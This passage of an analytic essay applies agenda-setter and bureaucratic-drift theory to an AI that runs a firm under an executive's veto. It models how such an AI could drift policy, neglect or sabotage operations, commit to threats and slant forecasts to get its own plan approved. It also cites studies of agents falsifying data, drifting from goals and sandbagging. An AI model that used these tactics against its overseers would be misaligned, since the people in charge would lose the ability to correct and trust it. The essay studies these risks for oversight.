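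### Owners who cannot agree on a correction

The closest established theory of drift concerns government agencies. In a 1987 article, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that politicians use administrative procedures to steer agencies without having to watch them. Their 1989 article, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explained why politicians cannot rely on correcting an agency after it has acted.

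In the model, the House, the Senate and the President each have an ideal policy, and a new law needs the consent of all three. They agree on a law, but the agency that carries it out implements a different policy. If the three ideal policies are the corners of a triangle, any move away from a point inside it makes at least one of the three worse off, and that one will block the move. The agency can therefore choose any point inside the triangle without being overruled by a new law. If it chooses a point outside, all three want a correction, but what they can agree on depends on where the agency has put the policy, so they are unlikely to get back to their original bargain.

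This does not depend on secrecy. McCubbins and colleagues reach a similar result for a three-member legislature that monitors the agency perfectly. The agency's new policy gives one member of the old majority a better coalition partner, so a different majority forms.

The same logic applies to a firm with two owners, whose ideal points are 40 and 60. Both must sign any instruction to the AI. They settle on 50, but operations drift to 60. The first owner, now 20 points from her ideal instead of 10, asks for a return to 50. The second owner has what he wants and refuses, so operations stay at 60.

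If operations drifted on to 65, both owners would want a cut. But the second would reject anything below 55, because 55 is as far from his ideal of 60 as 65 is. The owners could no longer get back to 50, even though they once agreed on it and their preferences haven't changed. An AI with an ideal point of 80 would do best to stop at 60, the highest level that the owners cannot agree to reduce.

McCubbins and colleagues use American air pollution law as a real example. After Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, the courts required the government to prevent significant deterioration of air that was already clean. The coalition that passed the amendments had arguably not anticipated this. The House, the Senate and the President wanted different things, and could not restore the original bargain or substantially amend the new policy. They could still change the procedures the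 Environmental Protection Agency had to follow in future. Because the courts started this shift, the case is better evidence that a changed policy can be hard to reverse than that agencies set out to change it. The theory also assumes a single round, and McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings can produce more complicated results.

A sole executive is in a better position than either owner because nobody else has to consent to reversing the drift. McCubbins and colleagues make a similar point about the President, who can fire agency heads and issue orders without waiting for Congress. An executive with such powers can order a return to 40, if someone will carry out the order. But a veto alone does not include the power to give orders. In many firms, a chief executive may also need the consent of a board or a large investor before changing course.

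### Presidents who act first

Presidents can also move the status quo before anyone votes. In the standard model, which William Howell published in 2003, the President acts first and Congress then decides whether to revise his action. Congress often cannot revise it, because it is divided and needs large majorities to end a filibuster or override a veto.

*Intra-Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action* (Foster, 2019) considers legislators who expect a presidential order. They should compare a bill with that order, because the old policy will not survive whatever they do. In 1942, Franklin Roosevelt threatened to interpret the law as letting him control farm prices, although the law excluded them, and Congress gave him that authority. Congress did not do the same over immigration. Bills to protect people who had come to the country illegally as children failed repeatedly, and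 in 2012 Barack Obama decided on his own to protect many of them from deportation. Foster's explanation is that interest groups may block a compromise in the hope of a better law under a later government.

Drift can influence an executive's decision before it happens. Suppose operations stand at 50 and the AI proposes 55, which is worse for her. If she expects operations to stay at 50, she refuses. If she expects them to reach 60 within two quarters even if she refuses, 55 is the better option and she should sign.

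However, the AI would get more by saying nothing and letting operations reach 60. Foster points out that a President who faces bad consequences for acting alone, such as public disapproval or a court fight, has a reason to offer Congress concessions. Similarly, the executive could expect an offer of 55 only if drifting harmed the AI's interests, for instance because heavy unapproved spending led her to reduce its order limit.

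### Drift without a plan to drift

The AI can move the fallback in this way without intending to. Suppose the executive judges the AI by sales growth, and nobody tracks the share of cash it reinvests. Each extra order of stock slightly raises expected sales, so the AI places it. After a year the firm is at 60, although the AI doesn't represent 60 as a target or the executive's veto as an obstacle.

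Experiments confirm that agents can break the limits people set for them in order to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 workplace tasks, each with rules and a performance target that was hard to reach within them. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The agent changed the laboratory results of the other 25 in the database, on the grounds that they were probably data entry errors.

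The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and nine of the twelve models had rates of at least 25 percent. Softer wording did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 25 percent of runs when the instructions only mentioned the target, compared with 17.5 percent when they demanded it. Li and colleagues caution that these rates do not predict how often agents misbehave in real deployments. The tasks were also short, at most 50 steps, so they show the pressure a target creates but not gradual movement over months.

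### How AI agents change over long runs

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run a simulated online shop for 365 days, in 48 runs, using product and demand data from a Chinese wholesale marketplace. Each agent started with 2,000 yuan in cash, a 1,000-yuan deposit and room for 50 products, and could change products and prices twice a day. The best combination of model and supporting software ended with 27.3 percent of the average net assets reached by three people without e-commerce experience.

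Many of the agents did less and less as the year went on. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. The shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to 3 on day 322. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, stayed active almost all year in one of the two software setups.

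These shops gradually shrank without anyone wanting them to, whereas the AI in the running example favours a larger business. A shrinking firm could still suit that AI, because if neglect cut reinvestment from 40 to 20, the executive would accept a proposal of 60.

Real drift may also be less steady than 5 points a quarter. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes results from a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and the models rarely recovered. An executive might see several good quarters followed by a sudden change.

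Agents can also lose an instruction. When the record of an agent's work grows too long, the software around it usually replaces older parts with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the agent's rules survive this. Each of seven models received a rule, worked through a long series of harmless tasks, and then got a request that broke the rule. No model complied with the request when it had the full record, but after a summary the models complied in 30 percent of cases. The rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38 percent when the summary left it out.

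Summaries increased violations most for rules specific to an organisation, from zero to 50 percent. Violations of general safety rules, such as not deleting a live database, rose by only 6 percentage points. Violations of one organisational rule, a $100 spending limit, rose by 43 percentage points. A policy of reinvesting 40 percent is the same kind of rule, since nothing in an AI's general training would lead it to choose 40 over 60. In a smaller test with three models, however, Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions that the software does not summarise.

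An AI can drift from its instructions in a particular direction, whereas forgetting a rule does not by itself push a firm in one direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, followed by twelve programming requests. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to abandon an instruction that went against security or privacy than one that supported them. When told to favour speed over security, GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in all ten runs.

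This resembles an AI whose operations move towards its own ideal point. The support is only partial because much of the pressure came from the comments, and the other two models in the study hardly drifted in that test. Many people would also welcome more security, but the person who gave the instruction had decided otherwise.

It is unclear how far drift goes if nobody intervenes. *ContextEcho* (2026) cites work by Dongre and colleagues in which drift levelled off within conversations of eight to ten turns. Its own study of 23 models in long coding sessions found problems that short tests miss, such as agents that stop following an agreed format. If a firm's drift levelled off at 50, the firm would be 10 points from the executive's ideal, compared with 40 points if drift continued to 80.

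Agents are also worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones correctly. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. The main goal was to reduce emissions, but the agents first had to pursue profit for a while, then switch back and sell the polluting shares they had bought. Across models and conditions, failing to sell the old shares was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares when nobody pressed it to do otherwise, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of the old ones it kept.

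Newer models drift less when they start afresh. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the share-trading test with the goal of maximising profit. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to that goal almost perfectly for 30 steps, despite messages urging it to put emissions first. When models took over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal.

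In a harder version, GPT-4o mini first bought low-emission shares for 32 steps, as instructed, and then failed to switch properly to pursuing profit. Most of the models that took over from it recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old shares. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps. A new AI that took over the firm at 60 might likewise spend new cash as the executive wished but leave the old leases and standing orders in place.

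## How a badly run fallback makes an executive accept more

Drift makes refusal worse for the executive by changing what the firm does, but the AI can also make refusal worse by running the firm badly, even if the firm's policy stays exactly where she wants it. Suppose the firm reinvests 40 percent of its free cash, as she wishes, but stock arrives late, customers wait a week for an answer, and two suppliers have stopped giving credit because the AI keeps missing payment dates. The AI then proposes to reinvest 60 percent. She may sign the new plan if she expects the firm to run properly under it, even though she doesn't want to expand.

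In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, residents approve an expensive new bridge because the old one is in a terrible state, whatever they think about the right level of spending. Applying this reasoning to an AI-run firm is an inference, but it requires only one extra term in the formula.

### Adding a running loss

The running loss, *d*, is the harm to the executive from badly run operations, counted in the same points as distance from her ideal. (In the formula for drift, *d* stood for points per quarter. From here on it means the running loss.) With a running loss of 20, she finds a badly run firm that reinvests 40 exactly as bad as a well-run firm that reinvests 60. She accepts a proposal *x* if

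|x − e| ≤ |q − e| + d

The AI again proposes the highest policy she will accept, or its own ideal if that is lower, so the outcome is

x* = e + min(|q − e| + d, a − e)

If the fallback is her own ideal of 40, the running loss alone decides how far the AI can move the firm:

| Running loss | Proposals she accepts | Outcome | Her distance from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 only | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 10 |
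| 20 | 20 to 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 to 80 | 80 | 40 |

A fallback of 40 gave the AI no leverage when there was no running loss, but with a running loss of 40, it lets the AI get its ideal policy of 80. If the loss were 60, the AI would still propose 80, and the executive would be better off signing, because she would be 40 points from her ideal in a well-run firm instead of losing 60 points to bad operations.

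The formula assumes that the firm runs well once she has approved the plan. If she expects the AI to miss payment dates under the new plan too, she loses the same number of points whether she signs or refuses, so the loss doesn't affect her choice. The AI gains leverage only from the difference between how well it would run the firm if she approved and if she refused. If she thinks an expansion would make operations more chaotic than they are now, she should refuse some plans that she would otherwise sign.

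### Few proposals, or large ones that she welcomes

Drift and bad running have opposite effects on the proposals the executive sees. After drift has moved the fallback from 40 to 60, the AI has nothing to gain from a proposal, so she sees few plans or none. If the fallback is still 40 but comes with a running loss of 20, the AI needs her approval to get to 60, so it has a strong reason to write a plan. She sees an ambitious proposal and approves it, perhaps with relief.

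The formula gives the same result. For any fallback between the two ideal points, the AI gains min(d, a − q) points by making a proposal. This gain is zero if there is no running loss.

Counting refusals would not alert the executive in either case. Under drift, she could notice that the reinvestment rate had risen without her approval. When the AI runs the firm badly, the rate matches the last approved plan every quarter, so she would have to look at delivery times, complaints and unpaid invoices.

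Drift and bad running can also work together. If operations have drifted to 60 and the running loss is 10, the executive will accept 70. If the running loss is 20, she will accept 80. At 5 points a quarter, drift alone would take eight quarters to move the firm from 40 to 80. An AI that drifted for four quarters and then proposed 80 to an executive facing a running loss of 20 could get there in half the time.

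### Whether the AI would carry out a threat

Now suppose that operations are running smoothly, and the AI warns the executive that they will suffer if she rejects its plan for 60. Whether she should believe the warning depends on what the AI would want to do after she refused. Late deliveries would not bring the plan back, so if the AI values smooth running even slightly, it does best to run the firm well. That leaves her with 40 and no running loss. In game theory, such a threat is not credible, because the AI would not want to carry it out. The executive can work this out in advance, so she refuses anything above 40.

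The AI can avoid this problem by doing the damage first. Suppose it neglects the old warehouse until the roof leaks and orders go out late, and the executive loses 20 points as a result. It then proposes to reinvest 60, with a new warehouse as part of the plan. Suppose the AI also loses 20 points from the late orders, which last for one quarter before she decides. If she signs an eight-quarter plan, the AI gains 20 points each quarter, or 160 in total.

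A badly run fallback makes the executive accept more only if the damage would outlast her refusal. If the AI could mend the warehouse roof in a week, she could refuse and wait for the repair, because the AI also wants to avoid late orders. The AI's proposal must also remedy the damage. A new warehouse would do that, but a new advertising campaign would not, so the damage would give her no more reason to approve the campaign.

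A threat can also work if the side that makes it cannot back out. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Mao's *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining* (1993) describes the model as having two stages, in which the parties first choose their threats and then state their demands. If they fail to agree, both must carry out their threats.

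Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, can divide 100 points between them, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's solution gives each of them 50. Now suppose Ann commits to a threat that, if they fail to agree, would make her lose 10 points and Ben lose 30. The solution then gives Ann 60 and Ben 40, because each starts from what the threat would leave them with and they split the gain from agreeing equally. If the threat would instead make Ann lose 30 and Ben lose 10, she gets only 40. In this kind of bargaining, a threat helps the person who makes it if it would hurt the other side more.

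An AI that makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals would not have to meet that condition. The executive compares the proposal with the harm she would suffer by refusing it, and harm to the AI does not affect her choice. A binding threat to impose a running loss of 20 would get the AI an outcome of 60 even if carrying it out would hurt the AI far more than her. But the AI may misjudge her. Oregon's school officials often misjudged their voters, and an AI that did the same with its executive would regularly have to carry out threats that also hurt it.

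Later work has looked more closely at why anyone would carry out a threat. Mao points out that commitment is voluntary in principle, and extends the model to let players choose whether to commit. Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, still treat commitment to threats as a key feature of their procedure, which allows any number of players. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two players interact repeatedly and can sign contracts. An executive and the AI that runs her firm are closer to this repeated case, so the argument that the AI would always run things well after a refusal is strongest for a single, final decision.

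How an AI might bind itself is mostly guesswork. It could set the scheduling software to end weekend deliveries unless the plan passes, or sign a supply contract that lapses if the plan fails. Someone with access to the software could reverse the setting, but an executive who depends on the AI for that access might not be able to reverse it in time.

The AI needs no commitment if running operations badly doesn't set back its own goals. Suppose its owners judge it by sales, and angry customers write to the executive personally. If the AI answers customers late, the executive may lose many points while the AI's goals are unaffected. The AI then has no reason to carry out a threat, but no reason to hold back either. If careful work takes computing time that the AI would rather use for something else, it has a reason to work carelessly.

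### Closing the Washington Monument

American officials have long suspected each other of running a fallback badly on purpose. They call this the Washington Monument strategy, or syndrome, after a dispute that Sully (2015) describes in *‘Washington Monument Syndrome’*. By December 1968, the National Park Service had lost 4 percent of its budget to cuts made because of the Vietnam War. Its director, George Hartzog, closed about 200 parks and monuments, including the Grand Canyon, Yosemite and the Washington Monument, on Mondays and Tuesdays. The public was furious, and by the end of March 1969 the service had $17 million back to reopen them.

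In the model's terms, Congress got the smaller budget it wanted, then saw how Hartzog ran the parks on it. He did not need a credible threat, because the gates were already shut. More money would also fix the problem immediately.

It is less clear whether Hartzog meant to force Congress to act. In his autobiography, he wrote that he had tried to spread the harm and keep it as small as possible in any one place. In the National Park Service's *Oral History Interview with George B. Hartzog, Jr*, he said he closed the parks because the administration and Congress had not funded them properly. Sully accepts that Hartzog was coping with a real cut, but thinks he was arguably also joining in the budget games he had watched presidents and Congress play. Closing parks two days a week looks out of proportion to a 4 percent cut, but closing a park for a day saves less than a full day's costs, so the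 comparison is weak evidence of his intent.

It is also unclear how much the closures hurt Hartzog. Richard Nixon fired him a few years later, and by Sully's account people saw the budget protest as the main reason. Hartzog himself put more weight on the White House's wish to stop the park system from growing. If Sully is right, an official who runs a fallback badly can get a proposal approved and still lose their job over it.

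The name seems to date from the mid-1970s. James Lynn, the head of the federal budget office, used it in 1976 when he spoke to a Senate subcommittee about zero-base budgeting, the same reform that worried Romer and Rosenthal. He said that whenever anyone asked the Interior Department to spend less, it replied that the monument would have to shorten its hours. Telling such offers apart from cuts that would do little harm required people in a separate unit.

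A *Washington Post* article the next year described a subtler version. Officials who had to rank their programmes put the ones nobody would dare cut at the bottom of the list, hoping the budget office would then approve the less important ones above them. An AI that ranks a firm's spending could do the same by putting customer support last and a new warehouse just above it.

Government shutdowns show how the running loss can grow while the fallback stays the same. When Congress and the President failed to agree on a budget in the late 1970s, funding lapsed but most everyday government work went on. From 1981, lapses began to close offices, parks and monuments. The fallback in both periods was a government without a budget, but refusing to compromise did much more visible harm in the second.

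Threatening to stop a service doesn't work if the service has already stopped. During a budget crisis in March 2013, a *New York Times* writer noted that the Washington Monument was no longer useful as a bargaining tool because it had been closed since an earthquake damaged it in 2011.

Hartzog's interview also includes a threat he never had to carry out. An assistant secretary's office had been giving orders directly to park superintendents. Hartzog told his regional directors that superintendents could follow such orders if they wished, but that he would cut a park's budget the next year by whatever the project cost. He then told the assistant secretary the same thing, and the interference stopped. According to Hartzog, the assistant secretary knew that the budget committee nearly always did what Hartzog asked. Hartzog was 85 when he told the story and is the hero of it, but it fits the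 theory, because he could carry out the threat with little harm to himself and had announced it to everyone who would be involved.

This tactic may be less of a threat to private firms. Econlib (2013) quotes the economist Richard Stroup, who found it hard to imagine a firm responding to a tight budget by cutting its most popular product, because it would lose too many customers to competitors. That risk gives a firm's owners a good reason not to damage their own business, and an AI whose goal is sales growth would have the same reason. But competition for customers does not protect the owners from an AI that loses nothing when customers leave, and nobody inside the firm competes with the AI to run operations.

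### Sabotaging a policy while the executive is trying it out

An AI could also gain from running operations badly, because this could keep the executive from learning that her own policy works. Hirsch and Kastellec (2022), in *A theory of policy sabotage*, model a political version of this. An elected politician, whose ability may be high or low, carries out a policy. A saboteur, such as an official or an opposing party, can either let the policy run or ensure that it fails. A voter sees what the saboteur did and whether the policy succeeded, then keeps the politician or brings in a challenger. One more round follows, with no election after it.

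Sabotaging a policy and letting it run both take the saboteur no effort, but he values successful policies, and sabotage gives up the chance of a success. In the last round, with no vote left to influence, he always lets the policy run. This is consistent with the argument that an AI would run the firm well after a final refusal. For example, Hirsch and Kastellec suggest that key Republicans who fought Barack Obama's health care law would still have preferred it to work if there had been no chance of ever repealing it.

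Sabotage can be worthwhile before the election. Applying this to a firm is an inference, and the numbers here are illustrative. The executive is trying a reinvestment rate of 40 for one quarter before choosing between 40 and the AI's plan for 60. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that 40 suits the firm. The quarter has an 80 percent chance of going well if 40 suits the firm and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. A good quarter would therefore raise her confidence in 40 to 67 percent, and a bad one would lower it to 25 percent.

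Suppose the executive is 50 percent confident in her policy of 40 and will keep it only if she is at least 60 percent confident. She would switch to the AI's plan now, but a good quarter would change her mind. If the AI openly wrecks the quarter, she learns nothing about her policy, so her confidence stays at 50 percent and she switches. If she needs only 40 percent confidence, she will keep her policy unless the quarter goes badly. Openly wrecking the quarter would then be a mistake for the AI, because she would keep her policy, knowing that it hadn't caused the bad result.

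Hirsch and Kastellec reach the same conclusion when the saboteur knows no more than the voter. The saboteur targets only "somewhat unpopular" politicians, whom the voter would replace on present evidence but keep after a success. He must also want the challenger enough to give up a possible success. An AI in the saboteur's place would need to care more about moving the firm to 60 than about having a good quarter at 40.

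If the saboteur knows more than the voter, the voter can learn from the sabotage itself. An executive might similarly reason that the AI would not wreck her policy unless the policy was about to succeed. In one equilibrium of the model, the saboteur interferes more often with able politicians, so voters rightly think better of a politician whose policy he wrecks. He still does it sometimes, because a success would improve the politician's reputation even more. If the politician is very popular, however, sabotage is a sign of low ability.

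The theory does not determine how much sabotage to expect when the politician is somewhat unpopular. Sabotage never occurs in one equilibrium and always occurs in another, and the voter is best off with none. Hirsch and Kastellec also leave for later research the possibility that sabotage changes the reversion point and so allows new bargaining, as a running loss does. Their model therefore supports the reasoning about when a saboteur would hold back, but it does not test the formula with *d*. It also mainly concerns sabotage that everyone can see, whereas an AI's resistance might be hard to tell apart from bad luck.

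### Neglect has the same effect

The Econlib post objects to the phrase "Washington Monument syndrome" because closing a monument is a strategy, not a syndrome. The difference matters less than it might seem to the executive who has to approve the plan, because the formula accounts for how badly the firm runs but not why. An executive who faces a running loss of 20 will accept 60 whether the AI planned the loss or paid no attention.

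The fallback could easily get less preparation than the plan. To draft a proposal for 60, the AI works out suppliers, staffing and delivery dates. Nobody asks it to do the same for carrying on at 40, so contracts run out and nobody replaces the staff who leave. By the time the executive has to decide, the firm is ready for 60 but not for 40. This might happen even faster if the owners reward the AI for growth, because an hour spent on a new product line raises expected sales more than an hour on old invoices.

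Neglect can also make the executive accept more without a credible threat, because an AI that lets things slide is not threatening anything. For the same reason, she cannot stop neglect by showing that she will not give in. A deliberate saboteur convinced that she would always refuse would have nothing to gain from the damage, but a neglectful AI would go on as before.

Most of the failures in early AI-run businesses gave the person in charge no extra reason to approve the AI's plan. The Stockholm café, for example, would probably have made the same ordering mistakes under any plan. The simulated online shops whose agents stopped acting for months are similar. The dismissal at the San Francisco shop is a better example of a badly run fallback making a proposal harder to reject, because the AI had neglected its own attendance policy and so worsened the problem that its proposal would fix.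 Nothing suggests that the AI intended this.

### What a veto is worth when nobody knows if the plan is good

So far, the executive has known exactly how much she would like the AI's plan. In practice she may find out only by studying it, and the veto is valuable because it lets her reject plans that turn out to be bad. A well-known model from AI safety can be used to measure that value.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game in which a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. If the human chooses rationally, the robot never does worse by waiting. If it also thinks the action might be either good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better, because she will stop the action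 exactly when it would do harm.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, all equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks, she approves 60 percent of the time and gains an average of 30 when she does, so asking is worth 18 and her right to say no is worth the difference of 8.

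These calculations all assume that stopping the robot is worth zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this assumption "without loss of generality", which is fair for their purpose because only the difference in value between acting and stopping matters. But in a firm whose AI also runs the fallback, the value of stopping can fall while the plan stays the same.

Suppose Alice has nowhere else to sleep, and refusing a booking would leave her at −20. She now approves 80 percent of bookings, including some she dislikes, and asking her is worth only 12. If refusing would leave her at −40, she approves every booking, and asking her is worth 10, the same as booking without asking.

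In general, write *u* for what the plan is worth to the executive and *r* for what the fallback is worth. If the firm approved every plan automatically, she would get *u*. With a veto, she gets whichever of *u* and *r* is higher. On average, the veto therefore adds

E[max(r − u, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all the plans she might receive. If *u* is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, she rejects a plan with probability (r + 1)/2. Each rejection saves her (r + 1)/2 on average, so the veto is worth (r + 1)²/4.

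| Worth of the fallback | Share of plans she approves | What the veto adds | Average worth of the plans she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

(The scale here is separate from the points in the running example. Zero is what a well-run fallback gives her.)

When the fallback drops from 0 to −0.5, the approval rate rises only from 50 to 75 percent, but the executive's veto loses three-quarters of its value. At −1, she can still refuse but never has a reason to.

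A smaller loss from the fallback is enough to make the veto worthless if the AI's plans are usually good. In another of Neth's examples, the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. A fallback of −10 would remove that small advantage, compared with −40 in the example with the greater risk of a bad booking. An executive who has come to trust her AI's plans might therefore not notice when her veto stops protecting her against the rare bad one.

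The last column of the table matters to anyone who infers what the executive wants from her approvals. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from her yes that the plan is better for her than nothing. With a fallback of −1, she says yes to every plan, so the robot learns nothing from her answer. If developers trained an AI on those approvals without accounting for the fallback, it might conclude that she liked everything it proposed.

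In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues let the value of stopping vary with circumstances and allow the human to know less than the AI. In one of their examples, an assistant has written code to delete some files, and only the user knows which version of the operating system she has. On the old version, the code is equally likely to be worth 3 to her or to crash her computer, which is worth −5, so running it is worth −1 on average. If the assistant always asks, she stops the code, because stopping is worth 0. If stopping were worth −2 instead, she would let the code run every time, even though it would crash her computer half the time.

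In both versions of the game, the AI and the human want the same thing, and a better fallback can only help her, so the AI would have no motive to worsen it. The games also leave out the setter's choice of plan. A setter that knew the executive's limits would usually write a plan that she found barely better than refusing, rather than sending her a random mixture of good and bad ones. She would then end up with about *r* and get none of the benefit that the table shows.

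### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call it "sandbagging" when an AI system does worse than it can in order to influence what people decide. In tests from 2025, some leading models deliberately gave wrong answers after reading that a high score would lead people to restrict them or not use them. Researchers designed these tests to elicit the behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work. In other experiments, models told to hold back on a task could sometimes do so without a monitoring system detecting it.

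Deliberately running operations badly would require the same ability, since the AI would have to perform badly to influence someone's next decision. But the models in those tests were trying to avoid a consequence for themselves and had no proposal of their own to get approved. There seems to be no documented case, in an experiment or a real firm, of an AI running operations badly to get a person to accept its proposal.

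A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could give an agent a simulated business to run, let it propose a policy that serves its own target better than the owner's, and give the owner a veto. They could compare how well the agent runs the business in the weeks before a decision and when no proposal is pending. If operations got worse only before decisions, and recovered only after approvals, neglect would be a poor explanation.

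## Who tells the executive what a rejection would bring

An AI can also strengthen its position without changing anything in the firm. When an executive decides whether to sign a plan, she compares it with what she expects to happen if she rejects it. If the AI writes the forecasts and runs the dashboards where she checks sales, stock and spending, that expectation comes mostly from the AI.

Suppose the executive wants the firm to reinvest 40 percent of its free cash, and it would keep doing so without a new plan. The AI forecasts that reinvestment would instead fall to 20 percent because old projects are ending, and it proposes 60 percent. If she trusts the forecast, she thinks refusing would leave her as far from her ideal as accepting, so she signs. Reinvestment then rises to 60 percent, although refusing would have kept it at 40.

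A false report of late deliveries would work the same way as real ones, and the AI would not have to let the warehouse roof leak. The executive would also find it hard to discover that the report was false, because once she signs, nobody sees what would have happened if she had refused. If she does refuse, the AI could cut reinvestment to 20 to make its forecast come true, though this would leave it 60 points from its own ideal instead of 40.

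If operations have drifted to 60, the AI gains from a dashboard that still shows 40, because the executive then sees nothing to correct. Assuming that things are always better than the AI reports would therefore not help her.

### Ignoring the forecast

Now suppose the executive ignores the AI's forecasts. She knows only that the fallback is either 20 or 40, and thinks the two equally likely. She accepts a proposal *x* if

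|x − e| ≤ E|q − e|

where E stands for the average over the fallbacks she considers possible. A fallback of 20 would cost her 20 points and a fallback of 40 would cost her nothing, so her expected loss is 10 and she signs anything up to 50. If the fallback is really 40, she gives up 10 points for nothing. Doubting the AI halves the damage, but to get her veto back she would have to know that the fallback is 40.

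Being uninformed does not hurt her on average if she judges the odds of each fallback correctly. When the fallback is 20, she still refuses anything above 50, while an informed executive would have accepted 60. She loses if she misjudges the odds, for instance because years of gloomy forecasts have made 20 seem as likely as 40 when it almost never happens.

Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *Asymmetric information and agenda control*, treated unequal information as a basis of the setter's power over public spending. They found some evidence of this in Oregon, where voters seemed to overlook state aid that their schools would receive whatever the result of the vote. Lupia (1992) instead assumed that voters know more about the status quo than about a new proposal, which is natural in a referendum because they already live under the status quo. An executive may be in the opposite position,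 since she can read the plan but depends on the AI to tell her how the firm is running.

### What a proposal reveals

Rosenthal distinguishes simple uncertainty, as in the example of 20 and 40, from strategic uncertainty, where people can learn from what others do. An executive who ignores the AI's forecasts can still learn something from its choice of plan. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to a case where only the setter knows what follows a rejection, so voters may learn something about the fallback from any proposal.

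In the running example, the executive learns nothing about the fallback from the AI's plan. The AI knows that her ideal is 40. If its plan revealed that the fallback was also 40, she would reject anything higher, so an AI facing a fallback of 40 will propose the same plan it would have proposed with a fallback of 20.

The result changes if the AI is unsure what she wants. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her ideal is 55 and a 40 percent chance that it is 40. If both sides knew that the fallback was 20, the AI would propose 60, which she would sign in either case. If both knew that the fallback was 40, the AI would do best to propose 70, which she would sign only if her ideal were 55. The average result would then be 58.

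If only the AI knows the fallback, a plan for 60 no longer convinces the executive that the fallback is 20, because an AI facing a fallback of 40 would also prefer a certain 60 to a gamble that averages 58. A plan for 58 can convince her, because an AI facing 40 gains nothing by choosing it over the gamble. The AI therefore proposes 58 when the fallback is 20 and 70 when it is 40, so she can infer that refusing would be bad for her if the plan is modest but not if it is ambitious.

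Banks (1993), in *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model*, found this pattern in a more general setting, where only the setter knows the fallback and only the voters know their own preferences. The setter asks for less and is more likely to win than when voters know the fallback. This would give an executive another reason to keep her limits private.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

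Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of laboratory experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), uses this definition. An AI's forecast meets it if nobody can check the forecast and the AI loses nothing by being wrong.

The standard theory comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows a fact, such as the level of demand, and sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests differ, in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges the fact falls in.

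Suppose the executive sets the reinvestment rate herself and the AI only advises her. Her best rate depends on demand and could be anything from 0 to 100, all equally likely. The AI knows her best rate but always prefers a rate 10 points higher. If she believed exact figures, it would add 10 to every one. But she can believe a rough report of whether her best rate is below or above 30. After "below" she chooses 15, and after "above" she chooses 65. If her best rate is exactly 30, the AI prefers 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so both reports suit it equally. If her best rate is lower, the AI prefers 15 to 65, and if it is higher, the AI prefers 65, so it reports truthfully.

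The larger the gap between their wishes, the less the AI can credibly tell her. In this example, no report is believable once the gap reaches 25 points, and the gap in the running example is 40.

An AI's forecast of the fallback can also be less informative than advice from someone with a constant bias. An adviser who always wants a rate 10 points above the executive's preferred rate still wants a low rate when demand is low, so his advice can still tell her something about demand. But an AI seeking approval for its plan wants her to expect a fallback of 20 whether it is actually 20 or 40. It would forecast 20 in both cases, so she learns nothing from the forecast and goes back to signing 50.

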